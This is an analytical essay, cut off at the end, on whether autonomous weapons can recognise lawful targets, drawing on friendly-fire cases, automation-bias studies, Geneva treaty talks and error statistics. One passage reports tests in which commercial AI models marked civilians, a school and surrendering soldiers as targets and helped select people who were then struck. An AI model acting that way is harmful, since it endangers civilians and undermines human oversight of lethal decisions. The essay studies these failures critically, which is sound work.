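Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software labels them, and it can fire with or without a person approving each shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

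One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, because its path and speed fitted the criteria. The UK Ministry of Defence found in its accident summary that those criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The equipment that identified the aircraft as friendly had probably lost power without the pilots knowing.

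The Patriot crew saw the aircraft only as an icon on a screen, which is how the system displays its computers' conclusions, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon indicated a missile heading for them. They lacked the wider picture from other units because their communications equipment had not yet arrived, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

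The crew approved the shot. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have relabelled the aircraft.

A human was in the loop here, at level 3 on Sharkey's scale, but the arrangement did little of what its supporters want. The crew did not catch the failure, and they made no real choice about the pilots' lives because they thought they were shooting at a missile. No individual was blamed either. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises US Central Command's investigation, which found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. The finding seems fair, but it shows that having a person approve an attack does not guarantee that anyone will answer for it.

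On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its software had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Accounts differ on what the people involved did. In the AI Incident Database, a heading above The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) refers to someone approving the shot. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes an officer ordering the launchers to "ready" while the system was in automatic mode, so that it fired without a separate order. If Scharre is right, the officer made the decision to fire without knowing it.

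The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot system had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also called Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. It appeared to have shot down nine of them, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

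The Defense Science Board (2005) explained that even a rare error mattered because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, for illustration, Patriot had tracked each flight once and mislabelled one in 20,000 as a missile, it would have reported about two false missiles alongside nine real ones. Nearly one in five of its missile reports would then have been wrong, even though it classified 99.995 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew told only that the system was extremely accurate would have had no reason to expect so many false reports.

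### When people introduce the error

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In this case, the ship's combat system had recorded the important facts correctly.

The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner climbing steadily after take-off from Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, checked the recorded data against what the crew had reported.

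| | What the system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet shortly before the launch | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Higher, and increasing |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code, which they linked to an Iranian F-14 fighter |

The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation. Arkin hopes a machine could avoid this failing.

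The display made the mistake easier to make. Individual consoles showed altitude as a number but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have saved it. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude at all.

The case therefore supports both sides. Those who want to remove people are right that software following a simple rule about climbing aircraft and civilian codes would have held fire, and those who want to keep them are right that the designers had failed to give the crew usable information. But such a rule helps only when the sensors are right, and the Tornado's label was wrong.

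*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake that involved no software. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

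Ramos nevertheless argues for keeping a person in every decision to kill in close ground combat. He thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions in the information he had might have prevented the mistake, but he wants such a system only to inform the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer sources of error.

His story is weak evidence that people catch errors, because he had experienced soldiers and several sources and still got it wrong. It is better evidence about responsibility, because he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. No one could truthfully have said that about an attack that software had chosen. The strike on the school at Minab would support either side only if an official finding established what selected the target and what the people who approved it knew, and the Pentagon's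 announcement of an investigation establishes neither.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that supervisors can fail, but not how often. Experiments give some idea, although most use volunteers instead of soldiers.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

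Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a weapon operator's in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures unmarked, and had to identify it and decide whether to fire. A robot gave them randomly generated advice. When this advice contradicted their judgement, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

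These participants could not look at the marked pictures again, so it was reasonable to defer to a machine they thought competent. A Patriot crew with only an icon to look at and a minute to decide would be in much the same position, while an operator with a good camera and time for another pass would have more to rely on.

Experience with AI may help reduce automation bias. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little and lower among those who knew more. A short course that introduces crews to an impressive new system could therefore be worse than a long one that also shows them its failures.

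### The faster and better the machine, the less the supervisor adds

A supervisor stops some wrong attacks, but she also stops some sound ones. Let *e* be the share of proposed attacks that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong attacks she stops, and *f* the share of sound attacks she stops by mistake. Let *w* be the number of needless refusals worth accepting to prevent one wrong attack. She does more good than harm if:

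> *w* × *e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose she stops 60 per cent of wrong attacks and 2 per cent of sound ones. For every 10,000 proposed attacks, the results are then:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong attacks she stops | Sound attacks she stops | Needless refusals per wrong attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 600 | 180 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 198 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | about 200 | about 33 |

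The invented figures are optimistic because they assume that she stays equally alert. A person who has seen 999 correct proposals in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one, as happened with the safety driver of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. If she stops only 20 per cent of wrong attacks at the lowest error rate, she makes about 100 needless refusals for each one she stops. She also catches fewer mistakes when she has less time to look.

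This trade-off can be read as a reason to remove the human supervisor once a machine is good enough. On this reading, the supervisor adds little, slows decisions, and may give false assurance that someone is checking. Cummings's certification would replace the supervisor with evidence gathered beforehand. The argument is strongest for a gun defending a ship, where one needless refusal to fire could get the crew killed.

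On the other reading, designers should slow the machine until a person can contribute. The Tornado case supports this, because a delay would probably have corrected the label. The Defense Science Board's advice to give Patriot operators more control supports it too. At the farm, a needless refusal usually leads to another circuit, or at worst an escaped vehicle, and many people would accept 33 needless refusals to save one surrendering crew. Slowing the machine does not keep the operator alert, though. She would also need practice with realistic failures and enough cases that depend on her.

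Neither reading works for every weapon, because the consequences of refusing vary so much. Removing the supervisor also requires knowing that the error rate is low where the weapon will be used, not just on the test range. An army that slows its machines while its rivals don't may lose to them, which gives states a reason to seek rules that bind all sides.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

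States began discussing those rules in Geneva on 16 November, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

The conference did endorse elements for a possible instrument, which a group of government experts had agreed on in September. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese report on the conference documents, these include responsible human command, suitable limits on targets, time and area, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They also include measures against automation bias and the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles. Its proposed prohibitions on targeting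 people and on unpredictable weapons were still missing.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol and have a draft ready in 2027. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements through negotiation instead of repeating the same discussions. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to move towards negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

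The United States proposed a non-binding document instead, with a first version by the end of 2029. The US argued that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The American point about revision has some merit, since a technical test fixed by treaty in 2028 could be out of date by 2032. But a treaty can set a duty, such as keeping a person able to refuse, and leave the technical details to guidance. Non-binding limits also do less to ease the fear of a faster rival, because a state can abandon them when the pressure is greatest. A protocol has a similar weakness, since it would bind only the states that joined, and the main military powers might stay out.

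The conference closed early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in rough translation, and must recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The mandate therefore avoids it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord instead.

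Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked the experts only for elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. They too must agree by consensus, so the states that opposed binding rules in November can block a recommendation for them.

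## Whether perception can supply the facts the decision needs

All four views rely on the perception layer. Arkin's governor applies its rules to the layer's list of objects, a narrow task is safe only if the weapon recognises its one kind of target, and a learned system gets information about the farm only through its sensors. Even an operator who approves each attack often looks at a picture on which software has already marked the targets. This section covers how often the label is right and whether a correct label is enough. The next covers how a wrong label affects the later layers.

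### What an object is and what the law says about it

The label "armoured vehicle" gives object 14's type, but an attacker also needs to know its legal status, meaning whether the law of war allows an attack on it. Software can often identify an object's type from its shape, heat and movement. Legal status depends on what people are doing, what they intend and what condition they are in, which an image may not show at all.

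| What the sensors may show | What its status depends on |
|---|---|
| An armoured vehicle with two people beside it | Whether the crew have surrendered |
| A soldier lying still | Whether he is badly wounded or taking aim |
| A large building next to a naval base | What people use it for now |
| A man on a roof with a telephone | Whether he is directing artillery or calling his family |

The man on the roof is the hardest case. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so his status depends on what he is saying on the phone and may change when he hangs up.

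Military procedure already separates identifying an object from determining its legal status. Van Roo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill* lists the six steps US forces used in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Identifying and locating objects come first, and "filter to lawful targets" is a separate step.

Better software can't always close the gap. Suppose that of every 100 men a drone films digging beside a certain road at night, 70 are burying bombs and 30 are clearing an irrigation ditch, and that the two groups look the same on camera. Software that always answers "lawful target" is wrong 30 times in 100. No amount of training on these pictures can improve on that, because the pictures do not contain the answer. In general, if *p* is the chance that something with a given appearance is a lawful target, the lowest error rate that anyone can reach from its appearance alone is:

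> min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

An operator who sees only the same film faces the same limit, but she can look for other information, for instance by waiting or by asking a patrol whether local farmers irrigate at night. A machine could do some of this too if its designers gave it enough time and connections to other sources.

People also get status wrong. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, mentions a US strike in October 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. Another US strike in the country, in August 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified the people it was targeting.

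The best-known attempt to have software judge people's status is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly listed tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. UPI's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* (2024) summarises claims that six unnamed intelligence sources made to +972 Magazine. They estimated that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would mean thousands of people on a list that long. One source described spending 20 seconds on each target as a "rubber stamp". The Israeli military denies much of this. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must verify each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot settle the facts without access to the systems.

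Even if the reports are right, the 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret. The army reportedly widened its criteria to include lower-ranking members and accepted weaker evidence. A wider definition counts some former errors as correct answers without any change in what the software can detect, so an error rate for status means little without the definition used.

### Where the confidence score comes from

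A typical detector marks the parts of an image that may contain an object. For each part, it calculates a raw number for every label on its list, and the number is higher the more the features resemble training examples with that label. A standard formula called softmax converts the raw numbers *z* into scores that add up to 1:

> score for label *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + …)

Suppose object 14 gets raw scores of 4 for "armoured vehicle", 2 for "bulldozer" and 1 for "truck". The formula converts these to about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

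The formula does not guarantee that the 84 per cent is the chance that object 14 is an armoured vehicle. If training had doubled all three raw numbers, the score would be 98 per cent, although the labels would still come in the same order and the detector would be right exactly as often. If the designers had left the correct label, "bulldozer", off the list, the score for "armoured vehicle" would rise from 84 to 95 per cent.

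A detector is well calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. Of all the objects it labels with a score of 90 per cent, 90 per cent should have the right label:

> P(label is right | score = *s*) = *s*

Engineers check this by collecting objects with similar scores and counting how many labels were correct.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental targeting program that was far too confident in its answers (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

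This is one official's summary of one test, and he didn't say how many trials it involved. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from his account which change caused the poor result, though Simpson blamed the training data. Later retellings have also made the test sound more like combat than it was. Katie Livingstone's 2026 report for Military Times, also carried by Air Force Times, says the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", whereas Defense One described a test.

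Engineers can often fix poor calibration by comparing the scores with results on fresh images and rescaling the scores to match. The fix holds for conditions like those in the fresh images. If the team collected the images over farmland in July, the rescaled scores may be badly wrong over the same fields in January.

### Why half the alarms can be false

A detector with low error rates can still raise many false alarms if real targets are rare, as with the Patriot's false missile reports. Suppose an aircraft's sensors pick up 1,000 vehicle-sized objects during a flight, and 10 of them are lawful targets. If the detector finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, it will flag about 10 targets and about 10 other objects on average, so about half of its alerts will be false.

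| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other objects | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |
| Total | 19.4 | 980.6 | 1,000 |

About half of the flagged objects (9.9 out of 19.4) are not targets. The detector still classifies about 99 per cent of all the objects correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure.

The share of flagged objects that really are targets depends on the base rate *b*, the share of targets among everything the sensors pick up. If *d* is the share of targets that the detector finds and *f* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then:

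> share of flags that are correct = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If 99 per cent of a detector's flags are correct over a desert battlefield where half the objects are targets, only about 9 per cent of the same detector's flags will be correct over a farming district where one object in a thousand is a target. No one can therefore say how reliable its flags are without knowing where it will fly. Armies fighting among civilians will usually face conditions closer to those in the farming district, and the proportion of objects that are targets will also change from day to day as columns move and refugees take to the roads.

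### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the detector flags anything. A stricter threshold also misses real targets that score low because they are far away or partly hidden. The figures below continue the example. The third row repeats the example's detection rates, and the other rows are invented.

| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
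|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Strict | 7 | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| Moderate | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Loose | 9.9 | 0.1 | 49.5 | 83% |

No setting is best for every weapon. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles might accept the loose setting, while for a weapon used over the farm, the danger to farmers favors one of the strict settings. But a vehicle that escapes may shell a village the next morning, so missing a target can also lead to civilian deaths.

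The law does not specify which row of the table is acceptable. Boulanin and colleagues hold that a user must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires. It would be hard to argue that the moderate setting meets this standard if the weapon attacks whatever it flags, but a commander cannot tell from the standard whether 2 per cent is low enough. Even a small error rate can lead to many wrongful attacks in a large campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war and claimed that all of them were legitimate. A hypothetical error rate of 1 per cent across 13,000 strikes would mean 130 attacks on the wrong thing.

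A threshold also can't screen for anything the score doesn't measure. Suppose a perfect detector finds 12 armoured vehicles among the 1,000 objects, all with high scores, and the crews of two have climbed out and surrendered. Raising the threshold will not prevent the two attacks that would kill these crews, because the score measures only the detector's confidence that each object is an armoured vehicle.

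### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

Engineers measure error rates on particular images, and the rates can change sharply when the weapon is used somewhere else. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the conditions in which it is used.

Project Maven, the US military's main programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, has struggled in unfamiliar conditions. *Point, click, destroy*, a 2026 review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that its models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A model learns whatever separates people from the background in the country where it is trained, and some of that is useless elsewhere. Maven's software also had trouble with snow in Ukraine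 and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

The correct label for the same image can change over time. Colijn and Podar list changes in legal definitions as a cause of what engineers call model drift. An army that starts moving ammunition in ordinary bread lorries produces the same effect, because an image that showed a civilian lorry in March may show a military target in May.

An enemy will also try to fool the software deliberately. Camouflage hides real targets, so the software misses them. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captured "less than half" of targets because they were still camouflaged. Decoys draw attacks to worthless objects, which wastes weapons and endangers anyone nearby.

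The Vanguard USA's *Ornadyne bird-like O1 drone fools sensors at Edwards* describes a small drone with flapping wings at a US Air Force event in September 2026. Its maker says that other companies' sensors classified it as a bird, though no government evaluator has confirmed this. If the claim is true, the threshold trade-off helps to explain it. Birds are a common source of false alarms, so makers tune counter-drone systems to ignore them, and those systems can then miss a drone that looks like a bird.

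Adversarial inputs exploit the model itself, using patterns that cause a wrong label although a person would see nothing odd, or nothing that mattered. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) warns that they make machine learning even less predictable. It explains that machines do not see as people do and have no understanding of meaning or context, which leads to mistakes "that a human never would" make. Newer models can describe a scene in fluent sentences, so the claim about context needs fresh evidence. The difference in how people and machines go wrong still matters, because camouflage that fools people has been studied for centuries, while an operator has no comparable feel for what will fool a neural network.

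Some soldiers will also pretend to surrender in order to attack, even though the law forbids it, and software that spares anyone with raised hands gives them a reliable way to survive. After a few such incidents, an army would be under pressure to make its software less likely to recognise surrender, and soldiers who really had given up would die.

### Measured performance, 2021 to 2026

The most widely repeated figures for military target recognition are Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times' summary of the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

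These figures are out of date, and they describe a system that helps analysts, not a weapon. They also combine misses and false alarms in one number, so nobody can use them to fill in the table for the farm. They illustrate a distinction in the ICRC's report between reliability, how often a system fails, and predictability, how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A commander who knew only the 60 per cent average would be badly misled on a foggy morning. The human analysts made mistakes too, in about one case in six.

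Maven has probably improved since. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a short commentary on Bloomberg's report, notes that the training data was skewed towards deserts, a fault that more data can fix. AI Chief's *Military's AI long before Claude's boom* says that US forces quickly collected new satellite images of Russian equipment in the snow and retrained the algorithms, with much better results. It gives no figures for the improvement.

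Demonstrations in 2026 show that small drones can now find, select and strike a target using onboard systems. In January, a drone over a snowy Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. This was a single strike within limits set by people, on a range with no civilian tracked vehicles, such as farm machinery, that the drone could have mistaken for a target.

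Ukraine has tested more systematically, but on an easier task. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported in September that seven makers of automatic guidance systems each had up to three attempts to hit a moving ground target. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from more than 500 metres away and hit the target without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven passed by hitting it at least twice. The trial measured only whether a drone could follow and strike a vehicle, not whether it could identify a lawful target.

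The most direct recent evidence on whether AI can judge a target's status comes from Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story from November 2026, describes Vals's tests of commercially available models from eight companies. In nearly 400 simulations modelled on Ukraine, Vals asked the models to find military targets in images that contained civilians and civilian infrastructure. The models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Anthropic's models did worst, and OpenAI's were among the best but still made mistakes.

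Vals also gave the models real satellite images of the area around Minab, where a strike in February had hit a school, and asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times, and OpenAI's models never did. In another experiment, which used synthetic drone images, the same Claude model helped identify four adults and two small children, and explosives then struck them. The model drew the right conclusion from the sequence of images only after the strikes, when it produced a statement that its answers seemed to be serving as "the confirmation step before strikes on people" and that it would stop.

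Vals called its work a simplified experiment. The experiment left out legal checks and human oversight, and the researchers had no access to the model versions that companies build for the government. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the examples broke the company's rules, and that the test assessed image recognition, not competence in a real military operation. The result of 22 out of 32 comes from one building seen repeatedly, so it can't serve as a false-alarm rate for schools in general. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the request, which suggests the results partly reflect how willing a model was to name a target. OpenAI's better score may come as much from caution as from sharper recognition.

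Despite those reservations, the results are evidence against expecting a capable general model to recognise protected people. Supporters of learned systems most need them to get the case of a crew with raised hands right, and current models often got it wrong even when they only had to look at a picture and answer.

The school shows that a picture may not reveal what a building is used for. According to Air Force Times, it stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. From above, a converted building may look much as it did before. But the school had a website and was active on social media. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the military missed a note that the building was a school. If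 these reports are accurate, the building's use was available in writing, but that information never reached the people or systems choosing targets.

### More sensors, better data and refusal

Optimists can accept most of this history and still expect the problem to shrink. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the capacity for error could be reined in "rather well", but said this claim needs continual testing. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects that language models work by statistical inference, so some error is unavoidable. Human analysts also make unavoidable errors, however, and a model's error may be preferable to theirs if it is small enough. The optimists' case therefore depends on how far engineers can reduce the errors and what they give up to do it.

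Adding a second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the aircraft flags an object only when a camera and an infrared sensor both identify it as a target, and that each has the error rates from the earlier example. If their errors are independent, the aircraft finds about 9 of the 10 targets and raises 0.1 false alarms instead of 9.9. But a bulldozer is large, hot and tracked, so it can fool both sensors. If every object that fools one also fools the other, the second sensor removes none of the 9.9 false alarms and only makes the aircraft miss more targets. Real pairs of sensors fall between these extremes. The second sensor also adds weight, power use and expense to an aircraft that the army may have wanted because it was cheap.

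Better training data is a promising way to help recognition software work in snow and jungle. The US Army trains its software on images from many environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged targets, and plans a live flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The main drawback is the labour and time required. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. The enemy can repaint its vehicles in less time than it takes to produce them.

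Training images of some military targets and situations are scarce. Carmakers can film as many pedestrians as they like, but Chinese and Russian missile launchers are much harder to photograph from every angle, as Defense One pointed out. Researchers fill the gap with synthetic images, which contain only the variations their makers thought of. The shortage is probably worst for surrender, since few crews have surrendered to a drone and even fewer have done so in footage that its owner will share. Labeling an image "surrendering" also requires someone to know what the people in it intended.

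The remaining proposal is to have the software hold fire or refer the case to an operator when its confidence is low. This is a sensible default for a weapon over a village, but like a strict threshold, it lets more targets escape. Referrals also require a communications link and the operator's time. If the software referred 5 per cent of the 1,000 objects, one flight would produce 50 referrals, and twenty aircraft would produce 1,000.

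Refusal has the same weakness as the governor's certainty threshold, because a wrong label with a high score still passes. The Air Force program would probably have withheld few of its wrong answers, since its confidence was high even though three-quarters of its answers were wrong.

### Evidence that would settle the matter for one type of target

No single accuracy figure could show that perception is good enough for autonomous weapons in general. For one type of target in one kind of place, a useful body of evidence would have these parts:

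- A definition of a correct answer in terms of legal status, written before the test.
- Separate rates for missed targets and false alarms, measured in the terrain, season and weather of the planned mission, with sensors like those on the weapon.
- Plenty of lookalikes in the test, such as bulldozers, ambulances and abandoned vehicles, and a team trying to deceive the software.
- An estimate of the base rate in the area where the weapon will fly.
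- A check that high scores stay accurate when conditions change.
- Results for trained people who had the same pictures, and also for people who had time to look again.

A later section covers how many trials it takes to support a claimed error rate. The companies that make the most capable models do not routinely gather this kind of evidence. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that these companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a language model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decisions.

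For missiles approaching a ship, the evidence can be obtained, because an object's course is almost enough to show whether it is a target, and the main lookalikes are friendly and civilian aircraft. The weapon's ability to tell those aircraft from missiles still needs careful testing, as the Tornado shot down in 2003 shows. For armoured vehicles in empty desert, an army could run most of these tests on a range, although it would have to stage surrenders and abandoned vehicles as well as intact tanks. Moving the same weapon to the farm would require new false-alarm rates, a new base rate and some proof that it recognises a crew that has surrendered.

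For people, a test would first have to establish whether the sensors record enough to determine status. Researchers could take recordings of real incidents in which people's status was later confirmed, and ask experienced officers to judge from the recordings alone who was fighting, who was wounded and who was a bystander. If the officers could not tell, training the software on more pictures of the same kind would not help, and the weapon would need information from a source other than its own cameras.

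## Whether an error in one layer stays in that layer

Suppose three teams each test one layer of the aircraft. The perception team finds that its layer labels 98 per cent of objects correctly. The planning team gives its layer accurate lists of objects and finds it always chooses a lawful action. The control team finds its layer always hits the chosen point. All three layers pass, but the aircraft can still destroy a farmer's bulldozer if the perception layer mislabels it, because the planning team tested its layer only on accurate lists.

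A result about one layer holds only if that layer receives the kind of input its team assumed. Engineers can write these assumptions down and check that the earlier layer meets them. This works well for a clock or a position fix, but badly for a trained model, because nobody can list all the conditions in which the model's labels will be right.

### What a label leaves out

The detector in the earlier example scored object 14 at about 84 per cent for "armoured vehicle", 11 per cent for "bulldozer" and 4 per cent for "truck". If the perception layer passes on only the label with the highest score, the planning layer plans as if object 14 were certainly an armoured vehicle.

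Arkin's governor requires the winning score along with the label, but this solves only part of the problem. Two objects might both score 84 per cent for "armoured vehicle", with most of the remainder on "wrecked armoured vehicle" for one and on "ambulance" for the other. A mistaken attack would waste a weapon in the first case but could kill patients in the second. A planning layer that receives only the top label and its score cannot distinguish the two cases.

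Designers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes how thresholds and filters between modules can discard information that later modules need. But designers have to choose which uncertainties to keep, because a planning layer can't consider every possibility in the time it has. If a scene contains 20 objects and each has three possible labels, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

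### Five steps in a row

Before it attacks, the aircraft has to work out its own position, detect everything near the vehicle, label the vehicle, keep track of it and estimate the harm. Each step relies on earlier ones. If each is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

> 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

About one run in ten therefore contains at least one error, even though each team can truthfully report that its own step is right 98 per cent of the time. For all five steps to be right in 99 per cent of runs, each would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

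Some errors make the aircraft hold fire, so this doesn't mean that one attack in ten would be wrongful. The calculation also leaves out how an error affects the steps after it. The 98 per cent figure applies to a step that receives good input, and an estimate of harm based on a wrong label may be far less accurate.

If the errors share a cause, such as fog, they tend to occur in the same runs, so more runs are free of errors than a calculation that treats the errors as independent would suggest. A shared cause therefore helps a chain of steps that must all succeed, but it makes checks meant to catch each other's misses much less effective, because they tend to fail together.

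### Two checks with the same weakness

Suppose the aircraft has two checks against attacking the wrong object, and each misses 5 per cent of wrong targets. If the misses are independent, both checks miss only 0.25 per cent. A common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several supposedly independent checks together, changes this. Let *m* be the share of wrong targets that each check misses, and *s* the share of those misses that come from a shared cause. Then, approximately:

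> share that both miss = *s* × *m* + ((1 − *s*) × *m*)²

If half of each check's misses share a cause, roughly 2.6 per cent of wrong targets would get past every check, about ten times the figure for independent checks. Shared misses account for 2.5 per cent and independent ones for about 0.06 per cent. The table gives the number of wrong targets, out of 10,000, that would get past every check.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks | Three checks |
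|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | about 1 |
| One in ten | 70 | 51 |
| Half | 256 | 250 |
| All | 500 | 500 |

If half of the misses share a cause, a third check with the same weakness is almost useless. Half is an invented figure, but in general, once a shared cause accounts for most of the misses, removing it does more good than adding another check.

Errors in the aircraft's layers could have many shared causes. Several of the governor's checks depend on the perception layer's list, so an error in that list can affect all of them. Two detectors trained on the same pictures may both fail to recognize bulldozers if the pictures include none. Engineers can make checks less alike by using different sensors, training data and teams. But checks that differ more will disagree more often, and if either one can block an attack, the aircraft will hold fire on more genuine targets.

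### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes in unusual detail how an error passed from one part of the software to the next.

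The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Its software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
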